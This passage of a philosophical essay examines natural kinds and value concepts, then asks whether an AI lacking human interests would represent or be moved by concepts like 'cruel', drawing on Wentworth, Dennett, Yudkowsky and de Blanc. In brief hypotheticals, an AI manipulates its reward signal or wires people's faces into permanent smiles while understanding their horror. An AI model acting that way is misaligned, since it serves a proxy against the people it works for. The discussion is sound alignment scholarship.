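The whale fits this norm, since people who stopped calling whales fish could call them mammals instead. The Kalam are a harder case, because they kept the cassowary out of *yakt* and gave it a category of its own. Slater allows for exceptions, because norms can conflict. The bat-eared fox is the only living species in its genus, and Slater thinks biologists accept this because they care more about classifying by descent. We could also say that the Kalam cared more about their relationship with the cassowary. This is reasonable,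 but it makes the norm hard to test, since we can explain any single-member category by saying that people cared more about something else.

The second norm is to classify by stable features. Alan Stern objected to the IAU's definition because, he said, astronomers classify things by their properties and not by what they are near. Slater thinks this is almost right. A platypus's ancestry isn't a feature of its body, but it is a good basis for classification because, unlike being in a pond, it stays the same when someone moves the animal.

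Having a clear orbit is less stable than ancestry. Debris crowded the orbits of the inner planets when the Solar System was young, so under the IAU's wording Earth may have become a planet only after the debris had gone. It could stop being one if a stray planet crowded its orbit. Margot's version largely avoids this problem, since nearby debris doesn't change a body's mass, but Earth would still stop being a planet if something threw it out of the Solar System.

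Outside science, people often need categories based on features that change. "Endangered" would be useless if a species kept that status however many animals were left, and so would the gardener's "weed" if it applied to a plant wherever it grew. Slater justifies the norm by the need to convey information about things, so it may not apply to categories used mainly to decide what to do. "Disease" is used for both purposes, which may be one reason committees keep moving its boundary, since a new treatment can change what doctors should do without changing the illness.

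Tradition also matters more for everyday words than it does in Slater's account of astronomy. The best reason English speakers have for drawing the line between bottles and jars where they do is that others already draw it there. That is reason enough, because anyone who drew a more sensible line would confuse people.

When people disagree about a norm, Slater suggests that they look at the aims behind it. This approach is promising for planets, because astronomers and geologists can agree that orbits and geology are both worth explaining. It helps less when people disagree about the aims themselves, and Slater accepts that no final authority can settle those disagreements. In 1973 psychiatrists had to decide whether calling something a disorder should depend on distress and impairment. On Slater's account, those who thought it shouldn't could be inconsistent, or wrong about gay men's lives,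 but their norm couldn't be false, and many people would want to criticize them more strongly than that.

### Phlogiston, fire and consumption

Some categories did disappear. In the eighteenth century many chemists believed that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. This explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air could absorb only so much phlogiston, and why heating ore with charcoal produces metal, since the charcoal could pass its phlogiston to the ore. But metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. Antoine Lavoisier argued that they combine with a gas from the air, which he named oxygen, and most chemists had accepted this by about 1800.

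The only use of the word "phlogiston" was to explain burning. Cooks and blacksmiths didn't need it to light a fire, and no law mentioned it, so it fell out of use when chemists began explaining burning without it. Many scholars once counted fire as one of four elements, and chemists now treat it as a process instead. But people still need to warn each other about fires and put them out, so they kept the word "fire."

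A category that scientists have abandoned may still have been useful. According to Slater, the philosopher Hasok Chang counts categories as natural kinds if they help inquiry effectively enough, even if scientists later think the inquiry was misguided, as they do with phlogiston. This seems a generous account of natural kinds, but phlogiston theory did help chemists see that burning and rusting are related.

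Everyday categories can also lose their purpose without scientists being involved. Slater mentions the old sense of "gentleman", which depended on a man's wealth and not his character. As people lost interest in ranking men by their land, the word came to describe manners.

Consumption is harder to reconcile with the claim that everyday categories survive scientific change. People used the word for illnesses, especially of the lungs, in which the patient wasted away. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which let doctors distinguish the disease from similar illnesses. Over the following decades ordinary speakers largely gave up the old word. They still wanted to know what was wrong with a sick relative and whether it was contagious, and "tuberculosis" served those purposes better. Fish survived partly because zoologists had no category that was more useful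 to cooks, but an everyday category can disappear when scientists offer one that serves people's purposes better.

### Why these six cases may mislead

People write about planets, fish and species because people have argued about them, so the six cases are a poor sample of categories in general. These cases leave out many categories on which scientists and ordinary speakers mostly agree, such as copper, and so probably make human interests look more important than they usually are. Even within the six, most members are uncontroversial, such as Jupiter among planets and herring among fish.

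The sample is also biased in the other direction. All six categories are still in everyday use, so they were bound to suggest that everyday categories survive. Including consumption would have given a different impression, and there may be many other abandoned categories that hardly anyone remembers. A fairer test would start with a list chosen without regard to which categories survived, such as every hundredth noun in Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary, and find out which ones people have stopped using and why.

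## Are value concepts like any of these?

People still use concepts such as good, fair and cruel, though they have often changed their minds about which things are fair or cruel. The suggestion that value concepts persist only because of human interests could mean that we *have* these concepts because of our interests, or that what they *apply to* depends on our interests.

People can have a concept because of their needs without those needs determining what it applies to. People have the concept of poison because they don't want to die or fall ill, and creatures that nothing could harm might never have thought of it. But arsenic still poisons people who don't care whether they live. In 1990 the philosopher Edward Craig argued that people came to have the concept of knowledge because they needed to pick out reliable informants. Even if Craig is right, whether a ferryman knows when the tide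 will turn depends on the ferryman and the tide.

What a concept applies to can also depend on us in more than one way. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people. What counts as poison therefore depends on whose body it is, but not on what anybody wants. A value concept might depend in this way on what people need, or it might depend on what they care about. These can differ, since a person can need to stop smoking and not care about stopping.

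### Goodness as a cluster of things people need

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, treats goodness as a cluster of properties held together by causes, much as he treats species. Besides physical needs, humans have social and psychological ones, which probably include friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. Boyd thinks the things that meet these needs tend to support one another. For example, friends look after us when we are ill, and good health makes it easier to keep up friendships. Mutual respect, education, democracy and fairly equal social relations probably help to keep the goods together. On this view, moral goodness is the cluster along with whatever holds it together, and an action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes either.

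On this view, people have to discover what is good. Boyd argues that nobody could have found out how much people need art until some societies gave some of their members the leisure to make and enjoy it. Similarly, people learned what democracy contributes only after the first limited democracies existed.

Boyd also has to explain why "good" refers to this cluster. He answers that the cluster influences how people use the word, so that over time what they say about the good tends to become approximately true of it. People can still make large mistakes. Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time. The divine right of kings seems a harder case, since the doctrine served kings and not human needs. Boyd replies that it could help kings only because people already connected talk of rights with real needs.

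Boyd's account answers G. E. Moore's 1903 "open question" argument against identifying goodness with anything natural, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*. Suppose somebody defines "good" as "tending to promote human welfare". We can still sensibly ask whether something that promotes human welfare is good, so Moore concluded that the two expressions don't mean the same thing. Boyd can agree, because he isn't defining the word. Water is H₂O, even though people could once sensibly ask whether it was.

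The account depends on human goods supporting one another, and Boyd accepts that this is an optimistic claim about psychology and society. Slavery gave some Athenian citizens leisure for politics and theatre, so the citizens' goods supported one another through an arrangement that harmed the slaves. Boyd could reply that the cluster covers everybody's needs, but it is much easier to believe that my health supports my friendships than that my goods generally support those of strangers.

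Boyd compares "good" with "healthy" because medical findings settle some unclear cases of health and leave others open. Bloomfield, in *Of Goodness and Healthiness*, uses the comparison to argue that moral properties are no more suspicious than properties everyone accepts. But philosophers disagree about health, which makes the comparison less reassuring. If Wakefield is right that a disorder has to be harmful, someone who doubts that there are facts about value can raise the same doubt about part of medicine.

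### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known objection to Boyd concerns reference. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth* and several related papers, adapt Putnam's story about a planet where the liquid that looks like water isn't H₂O. The people on Moral Twin Earth are much like us, but they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. They use the word "good" as we do, to praise people and to decide what to do, but their use of it is influenced by certain rules, such as keeping promises whatever the result, while ours is influenced by the consequences of actions.

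Suppose a woman promised her dying brother that she would spend his savings on a monument to him, but gave the money to a hospital instead. We call this good, and the people of Moral Twin Earth say it isn't. On Boyd's theory of reference, our word refers to one property and theirs to another, so both statements can be true and the two groups don't disagree. That is the right result for water. If we say that our lakes contain water and they say that theirs contain none of *our* water, the two statements don't conflict. But most people think the two groups do disagree about the monument case, and Horgan and Timmons conclude that "good" doesn't get its reference in the way "water" does.

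*Moral Kombat* gives a general form of the argument that applies to more than Boyd's theory. If facts about a community fix the meaning of its moral words, then two communities that differ in those facts will only appear to disagree. The rigid version of the response-dependent view faces the same problem. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think any version of naturalist realism that faces this objection is hopeless.

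Defenders of realism have several replies. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes critics who accept that the two groups don't disagree and say our intuition that they do is mistaken. Others try to explain the intuition away. Horgan and Timmons answer one such attempt, by Jorn Sonderholm, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. David Brink changes the theory of reference so that moral words refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects that this commits Brink to anti-realism about truth, which is hard to reconcile with moral realism.

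Boyd's paper suggests a further reply. He says we recognize a word in another language as a moral word partly because its users connect it with human goods and harms. If promise-keeping on Moral Twin Earth had nothing to do with how anyone's life went, we might doubt that "good" was the right translation of their word. If it did affect people's lives, their word and ours would have some connection with the same needs, and we would have something to disagree about. This reply is stronger the more alike the two peoples are, and Horgan and Timmons can always make them less alike in their example.

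The two groups could also be in conflict without contradicting each other. If they had to run a hospital together, one would want to accept the woman's money and the other would want to send it back. Two people who want to watch different films are in conflict in the same way, though neither has said anything false. This kind of conflict may be all our intuition detects. But then "good" partly expresses a decision about how to act, and Boyd's theory leaves that out.

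Boyd admits that, on his view, goodness is not necessarily connected to motivation. Normal humans who recognize that an act is good will usually have some reason to do it, because the good consists in meeting human needs. He also thinks that people without sympathy tend to be worse at *judging* what is good, because most of us find out how others are doing by imagining ourselves in their place. But a con artist might find this out by using a theory of psychology. Boyd also allows that nonhuman thinkers could understand all the facts about goodness and be "entirely indifferent to them in choosing how to act".

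### Foot's comparison with plants and wolves

*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* tries to answer Horgan and Timmons with an idea that goes back to Aristotle. In this view "good" always works like "small". A small elephant isn't a small thing, and we can't say whether something is good without knowing what kind of thing we are judging it as. A morally good person is good as a human being. If the people of Moral Twin Earth were human, we and they would presumably be disagreeing about the same subject, what makes a good human being.

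Philippa Foot developed the best-known modern version of this idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She began with plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so something is wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt. The standard comes from how a kind of creature lives and reproduces, not from the interests of the person judging it, so shallow roots are a defect in an oak even if we prefer them because they make it easier to dig up.

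Foot argued that we judge people's characters in the same way. Humans depend on trusting one another when nobody can enforce an agreement, so someone who breaks promises whenever it is convenient has a defect, as the lazy wolf does. She discusses the explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him and kept the promise even when the man was asleep. Nobody would have known or suffered if he had broken it, but human life goes better when there are people who can be trusted in such cases.

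Foot's account resembles Boorse's account of disease, since both find standards in the functions of living things. But Boorse used survival and reproduction as the goal, and Foot denied that human good is so narrow. She thought being unable to have children is a defect but choosing not to have them need not be. This avoids some ugly conclusions but makes it harder to say where the standard comes from, because biologists can study what helps humans reproduce but have no comparable way to discover what human life is for.

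The facts about animals are also less helpful than Foot's examples suggest. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which brings the mothers back into heat sooner. A male that spared them would probably leave fewer descendants, yet we don't want to say that a human stepfather is defective if he spares his stepchildren. Foot could correctly answer that humans live differently. But humans have also lived by raiding, and we need some reason to count promises but not raids as part of the human way of life.

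McDowell raised another difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. It could recognize that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join in. Foot's answer was that acting on such considerations is part of reasoning well for a human, so someone who sees no reason to keep promises is reasoning badly. But a person who doubts this will probably not accept Foot's account of good reasoning. So if her theory works, an outsider can use it to find out which humans are good ones, but it gives the outsider no reason to prefer them.

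### Can an outsider learn to apply "cruel"?

Some value concepts also describe. Learning that a teacher is cruel tells us more about them than learning only that they are bad. Philosophers call concepts such as cruel, brave and tactful "thick", and concepts such as good and wrong "thin". Non-cognitivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs, often hope to divide a thick concept into a description and an attitude. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that, if this division worked, someone could learn the descriptive part without evaluating anything.

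McDowell questioned this in 1981. In the central passage, which Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell argues that the things a value concept applies to may have nothing in common that can be described in non-evaluative terms. Other philosophers call this the shapelessness of the evaluative. It is compatible with the principle that two acts can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. Each cruel act may be cruel because of its ordinary features, even if all cruel acts share no ordinary feature.

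Väyrynen collects good examples from McDowell's supporters. Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as possible ways of being cruel, and notes that the pain of a spinal tap doesn't count. Simon Kirchin describes a child who wants some chocolate. Refusing might be cruel, or it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, but sharing might still be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Debbie Roberts argues that if a value concept had a matching non-evaluative category, an outsider could learn to apply the concept exactly as insiders do without engaging with their evaluations. She finds this implausible.

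Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that there must be some pattern for a learner to find. Children learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to acts unlike any they have seen, mostly as other people do. If the examples had nothing in common, it would be a mystery how a finite mind could apply the word to new acts, or how different minds could apply it in the same way. The abstract of their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* illustrates how descriptive information drives moral judgement. We judge an act wrong when we learn that it breaks a promise, then right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that more lives were lost as a result.

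McDowell's supporters can say that the children do find a pattern, but an evaluative one. The children come to see what is objectionable about teasing and then recognize the same thing in an unkind silence. That doesn't fully answer the reply, because children learn only from ordinary sights and sounds, so their brains must somehow get from those to the verdict. The route could be very complicated, as it is when we recognize a face, and might still amount to a pattern.

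*Shapelessness and predication* discusses a second argument of theirs, that predicates apply to things because of how those things are, so the things must have something in common. Each key that opens a door in a particular town does so because of its shape, but these keys need not share any shape that other keys lack. They have in common their relation to the town's locks. Somebody who examined the locks as well as the keys could predict whether the next key would open a door, which nobody could do from the keys alone. Similarly, cruel acts may have in common their relation to human concerns, and predicting which acts are cruel may require understanding those concerns.

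If so, McDowell's outsider has to study the insiders as well as the acts. It doesn't follow that the outsider has to *share* their concerns, just as a hotel manager doesn't have to smoke to pick out the ashtrays. Roberts describes an outsider who doesn't engage with the insiders' evaluations, but people can engage with evaluations they reject. Some concerns may be hard to understand without having felt them, but that is a practical difficulty, and it's unclear how large it is.

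Väyrynen raises a different doubt, about whether any of this is special to values. Nobody has produced a good definition of "horse" or "painful" that avoids those concepts, and some biological concepts about the structure of organisms also seem to resist translation into other terms. So the difficulty of saying what cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel" shows at most that cruelty can't be reduced to something else. Väyrynen also points out that McDowell set out only to show that shapelessness is possible. The argument leaves open whether "cruel" is more like "red" or more like "horse".

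### Queloz on the concepts we need

Matthieu Queloz starts from the first of the two claims and asks why we have value concepts and whether we should keep them. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), he argues that we have reason to use a concept if we need it, and that what we need depends on our concerns, abilities and circumstances. On his view, a concept's authority doesn't come from timeless foundations or from virtues such as precision and consistency.

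This goes beyond usefulness for a single purpose, as the concept of honour can show. Where herders live far from any police, a man who lets others insult him may soon lose his animals, so people may need a concept of honour that requires him to retaliate. If reliable courts arrive, people no longer need that concept, and it may do more harm than good, even though everyone still cares about keeping their animals.

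Queloz also argues that we sometimes need concepts that are vague or that conflict with one another. If philosophers redefined liberty so that a just tax never reduced it, the concept would be tidier, but taxpayers who felt they had lost something could no longer use it to say so. Biologists kept a messy concept of species for partly similar reasons.

A needs-based account explains well why people keep value concepts and why they sometimes give them up, but it is less clear what to say when people's needs conflict. Ideas about female chastity have met some men's need to control women, and the women would have been better off without those ideas. Taylor's tests had the same limitation, because they didn't evaluate the interests a classification serves. Queloz can tell us to look at everybody's needs, but deciding how much each person's needs should count requires concepts like fairness, which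 are among those we wanted to assess. We may have to examine some value concepts while relying on others, much as Quine thought we have to use science to examine science.

The account also leaves the second claim open. Even if people have the concept of cruelty because they need to restrain one another, the concept could apply to a real cluster of properties, as Boyd thinks, or to whatever provokes a certain response.

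### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

If people everywhere have similar needs, they should value some of the same things. In 2019 the anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages about seven kinds of behaviour and recorded whether people there considered each one good or bad. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where the ethnographer reported that people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others.

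The table lists the seven behaviours and the problem that each helps to solve, according to the theory. The last column is a rough attempt to say what agents would have to be like to face that problem.

| Behaviour | Problem | Agents who would face it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Raising and protecting those who share one's genes | Those that reproduce and have kin |
| Helping one's group | Acting together for a joint benefit | Those that can do more together than alone |
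| Returning favours | The temptation to take help and give none | Those that deal with each other repeatedly |
| Being brave | Contests over something both sides want | Those that can lose something by fighting |
| Deferring to superiors | The same contests, between unequal rivals | The same, if they differ in strength |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | Bargaining over a share | Those that want the same divisible things |
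| Respecting prior possession | Deciding who gets something without a fight | Those that can tell who had it first |

The near-unanimity is impressive, but the descriptions are fairly general. People who agree that it is good to help one's group may disagree about who belongs to it and what may be done to everyone else. Ethnographers also chose what to write down, and they mentioned fair division in far fewer societies than bravery. The study also does not show that morality consists only of cooperation, because Curry and colleagues looked for these seven behaviours and not for, say, rules about food and sex.

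Only the first row depends on anything close to human biology, and even that applies to most animals. The problem of returning favours can arise for any agents that meet again. Suppose two partners each get 3 points if both help and 1 if neither does, while one who cheats a helpful partner gets 5. If the victim never helps again, the cheat gains 2 points now and loses 2 at each later meeting. Helping is therefore at least as good as cheating if the partners can expect at least one more meeting on average. This calculation doesn't depend on the partners being human. Some animals also seem to follow a rule of possession. In 1978 the biologist Nick Davies reported that when two male speckled wood butterflies disputed a patch of sunlight, the one already there always won, though later researchers have disagreed about why.

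These categories therefore do fairly well by Franklin-Hall's standard, since agents with many different aims would have a use for them. "Cheat" might be a category that almost any sociable creature needs. It still depends on interests, though not distinctively human ones, because agents that wanted nothing would have no dealings in which to cheat. Having a use for the category also doesn't make a creature honest. A creature could keep careful track of who cheats to avoid being caught, or to find partners who are easy to exploit. It would have Curry's categories but only the beginnings of a reason to be honest. That reason would disappear whenever the creature expected no further meetings, and it wouldn't explain why Miklouho-Maclay kept his promise to a man who was asleep.

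Cooperation also explains some value concepts much better than others. People who object to keeping hens in tiny cages don't expect anything in return from the hens, and the hens can't retaliate. Part of the explanation may be the sympathy that Boyd describes, which makes us care about suffering that doesn't harm us. Agents could solve all seven problems with their own partners without feeling sympathy for anyone else.

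## Would an AI without human interests keep value concepts?

An AI could have goals and deal with other agents without needing food, friends or approval. It might well find a category like "cheat" useful. Whether it would also keep concepts such as cruel, fair and good depends on whether keeping a concept means representing it, reasoning with it or being motivated by it.

People can also understand a concept without reasoning with it, or reason with it without being moved by it. A historian of astrology can say what astrologers would predict for someone born under Leo, but never uses the sign to work out what that person is like. An interrogator who picks the cruellest threat because it will work soonest reasons with the concept of cruelty but isn't moved by it, at least not in the right direction.

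### Trees and other natural abstractions

The best-known argument that an AI would at least represent our value concepts is in *Alignment By Default* (2020), by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Wentworth imagines a computer simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It contains all the information about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would also contain their values, without marking where those values are.

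Real systems can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. Nobody across a field could detect the exact positions of an oak's molecules, because the random motion of the air drowns out their effects, but the oak's size and shape still make a difference. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes all the information about a thing that matters far away, and if the exact distance makes little difference. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners would converge on these summaries, because a learner with limited capacity predicts better with them.

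Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. Evolution put human values together haphazardly, but it did the same with trees. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained only to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

The step from trees to values is the weakest part of this argument. A system could have excellent concepts of the things people care about, such as food, friends and pain, without having a neat concept of cruelty. To predict that a child will cry when someone takes her toy, it needs to know about children, toys and this child's wishes, but it may never need to group taking the toy with teasing and neglect.

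Wentworth also describes how a system might come to be motivated by human values. Suppose its makers first train it to predict and then train it on feedback about what people want. The feedback is always flawed, since people make mistakes and reward what looks good. But a system that already represents human values could score well just by acting on that representation. For this to work, the feedback has to be accurate enough to point to human values, and noisy enough that the system never learns to score better by modelling the mistakes. Wentworth wasn't sure that any feedback meets both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent if the system already has a simple representation of human values. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it has one gives 7 to 14 per cent, which fits his overall estimate of about 10. These are guesses, but he thought a system was much more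 likely to represent our values than to be motivated by them.

### Two batches of dice rolls

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, the parts of the system are independent, so that one part tells us nothing more about another.
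- Redundancy: we can recover the latent from any one part.

One of their examples is a die of unknown bias. For simplicity, suppose the die is equally likely to be fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. We roll it in two batches of 500. Before the first batch, we expect about 125 sixes in the second, halfway between the 83 we expect from a fair die and the 167 we expect from a loaded one. If the first batch contains 170 sixes, we should now expect about 167 in the second. But if we had already known that the die was loaded, the first batch would not have changed our prediction for the second, which is what mediation means here. Redundancy holds almost perfectly, because we would misidentify the die from either batch alone less than once in 10,000 times.

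Other facts about the rolls meet only one condition.

| Possible latent | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the die is fair or loaded | Yes | Almost always |
| The complete record of the first batch | Yes | No |
| Whether both batches contain a six | No | Yes, since they practically always do |

Suppose Alice thinks of dice as fair or loaded, while Bob thinks only about where a die's centre of mass is. They make the same predictions about the two batches, and in each model the batches are independent given the latent. By the theorem, Bob's latent must then determine Alice's. The batches resemble each other only because of the die, so Bob's latent has to include everything they share. Whether the die is loaded shows up in both batches, so the position of the centre of mass must determine it.

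Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent guarantees a translation. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his latent, since the batches are independent given that record. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if her latent is recoverable from that record. Bob could also use the record of the second batch, so her latent has to be recoverable from each.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin that could have any bias, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, with about 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about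 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

This is a strong result about representation. It covers any model Bob might have, so it is close in spirit to Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks. But Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what they expect to observe in them. Natural latents don't always exist, and when one does, Alice still has to find out how it appears in Bob's model. Bob might never use it as a category of his own. The theorem also doesn't include what either of them wants.

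Whether cruelty is a natural latent depends partly on how much of human life a model has to predict. Suppose a cruel teacher has two frightened classes. We could learn about the teacher from either class, and once we know what the teacher is like, knowing one class's mood barely helps us predict the other's. So there is probably some trait of the teacher that any good model of the school would determine, but it might be closer to "frightening" than to "cruel". A stern and fair teacher could have two equally silent classes, and a teacher who torments a single pupil might have one class that shows no sign of it. A model that also predicted what the pupils say about their teachers 20 years later might have to distinguish stern teachers from cruel ones.

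A concept is also easier to explain when two agents already have more in common. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a Chinese speaker can learn the English word "horse" from a one-line dictionary entry, but someone whose culture has no horses would need a description of their anatomy and behaviour. Similarly, an AI that has learned from a great deal of human writing may need only a short explanation of "cruel". One that has learned only from telescope data would need a much longer one.

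### Predicting people from physics alone

Wentworth's argument depends on learners having limited capacity. An AI with enormous computing power might predict everything from physics and need no summaries. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a reason to think the summaries would still describe something real.

Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some dots printed in the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the blocks and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description. Even very noisy patterns can qualify. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730, so the description is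 still shorter than the full list. If half are wrong, the description is no shorter, so there is no pattern.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort. Anyone can predict that you will duck if somebody throws a brick at you. A prediction that followed the light from the brick to your eyes, and the signals from your eyes to your muscles, would be hopelessly long, though Dennett doesn't say it would be wrong. He discusses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a single rule, in which people could in principle build a computer that plays chess. Someone who applied the rule to each of the trillions of squares could predict every move correctly without noticing that they were watching chess.

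An AI that lacked the computing power to predict people's behavior from physics would have reason to represent their beliefs and desires and use them in its predictions. Value concepts pass Dennett's test if they further shorten the description of that behavior. "Cruel" probably does, since it connects the pupils who avoid a teacher, the parents who complain and the newspaper that reports the story.

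But Dennett also thinks that one person's behaviour can contain several real patterns. Two people with different interpretations of a woman might each predict most of what she does and make money betting on it, but disagree about some important cases, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation is right, and that the choice can be up to the observer. An AI might similarly predict us well using categories that overlap with "cruel" and "unfair" but don't match them. Millhouse (2021) offers a stricter test, under which a system has a pattern if a short program can interpret it as having that pattern. This makes patterns less dependent on the observer, but more than one interpretation might still pass.

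### Smiles and heaps of pebbles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building more intelligent machines that valued it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would tell smiley faces from happy human faces as easily as we do.

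Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that examples alone don't determine a category. There are eight possible images with three black-or-white pixels, and any set of them could be a category, which gives 2⁸, or 256, possible categories. If we label five of the images, eight categories still fit our labels, one for each way of labeling the other three. An image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. How a machine classifies an image it hasn't seen therefore depends on how it generalizes, as it did with green and grue.

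But children face the same problem, and they learn "smile" from a modest number of examples. The natural abstraction hypothesis would explain how, if learners in the same world tend to generalize alike. Yudkowsky makes a better point when he argues that the boundaries of some categories depend on what we value. A tiny molecular face seems obviously not to be a smile when we are deciding what a powerful machine should produce, but someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that no earlier example settles. Yudkowsky writes that photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece wouldn't show a machine whether it is murder to withdraw life support from someone with severe brain damage who can still breathe. People have had to argue about that on moral grounds, and they still disagree.

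Yudkowsky adds that a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't have fixed Hibbard's plan. A powerful enough machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would be applying the category correctly, and it might predict in detail how horrified people would be, but it would be motivated by the smiles and not by the horror.

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) makes the same point with a story about a species that cares above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members accept heaps of 23 and 29, and they once built heaps of 91 but later scattered them in shame. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but most readers notice that the correct numbers are prime (91 is 7 × 13). Most of the pebble-sorters see no danger in building a superintelligent AI, because they assume that any mind that clever would see that a heap of 8 is wrong, and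 would correct its own goal if they had told it to build heaps of 91.

We relate to the pebble-sorters as an AI without human interests would relate to us. We understand their standard, that a heap should contain a prime number of pebbles, better than they do, and could settle their disputes in seconds. We even reason with prime numbers for our own purposes, such as encrypting messages, yet we feel no urge to scatter a heap of 8. So an agent can represent a standard and reason with it without being moved by it.

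If the pebble-sorters had built an AI that aimed at whatever they meant by "correct", and not at 91, its intelligence would have led it to the primes, so the story doesn't show that understanding is useless. The story illustrates the view that morality is like pebble-sorting more than it argues for it, and it doesn't refute philosophers who disagree. Foot would say that someone who sees no reason to keep promises is reasoning badly, and nobody thinks that about someone who is indifferent to heaps of pebbles. But Boyd, who believes in moral facts, also accepts that nonhuman thinkers could understand them and not care, so the point doesn't depend on scepticism about morality.

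### Goals that lose their subject

Even if people built an AI that was moved by one of our value concepts, it might lose the concept as it learned more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks those things, it has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

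In de Blanc's small example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc looks for translations between the two models that let each simulate the other as accurately as possible. The best translation his program found matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matches the new middle position about equally with the old second and third. The agent's goal becomes standing at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

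For some other goals, the same translation gives a less obvious answer. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, that position would still be worth 1, but the new middle position would be worth about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implied that the middle was half as good, because the old model had no middle position.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would be too slow for large models. One alternative is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since perceptions don't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because we want the agent to change the world, and it might learn to manipulate the signal.

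People face such crises too. Someone who wanted to protect the living once had little trouble telling who was alive. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, and doctors and legislators had to decide whether those patients were alive.

Natural latents might prevent some of these crises. De Blanc mentions an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. But temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent. We can measure it from any fair-sized portion of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, distant portions are roughly independent. A new model that explains the same observations has to determine the temperature, so an agent that cared about temperature and not about atoms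 could keep its goal. It is less clear that "cruel" would survive so easily. If new technology let people copy a mind and delete the copy, an AI's old concept of cruelty might not settle whether the deletion was cruel. People would decide by arguing from what they care about, but an AI without those concerns might adopt whichever answer made its model simplest.

### If people mattered less to prediction

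The main reply to these worries is that an AI has to predict people in order to predict prices, elections or traffic. People strike over unfair pay and vote against politicians they think dishonest, so value concepts will be useful to the AI whatever its own interests are.

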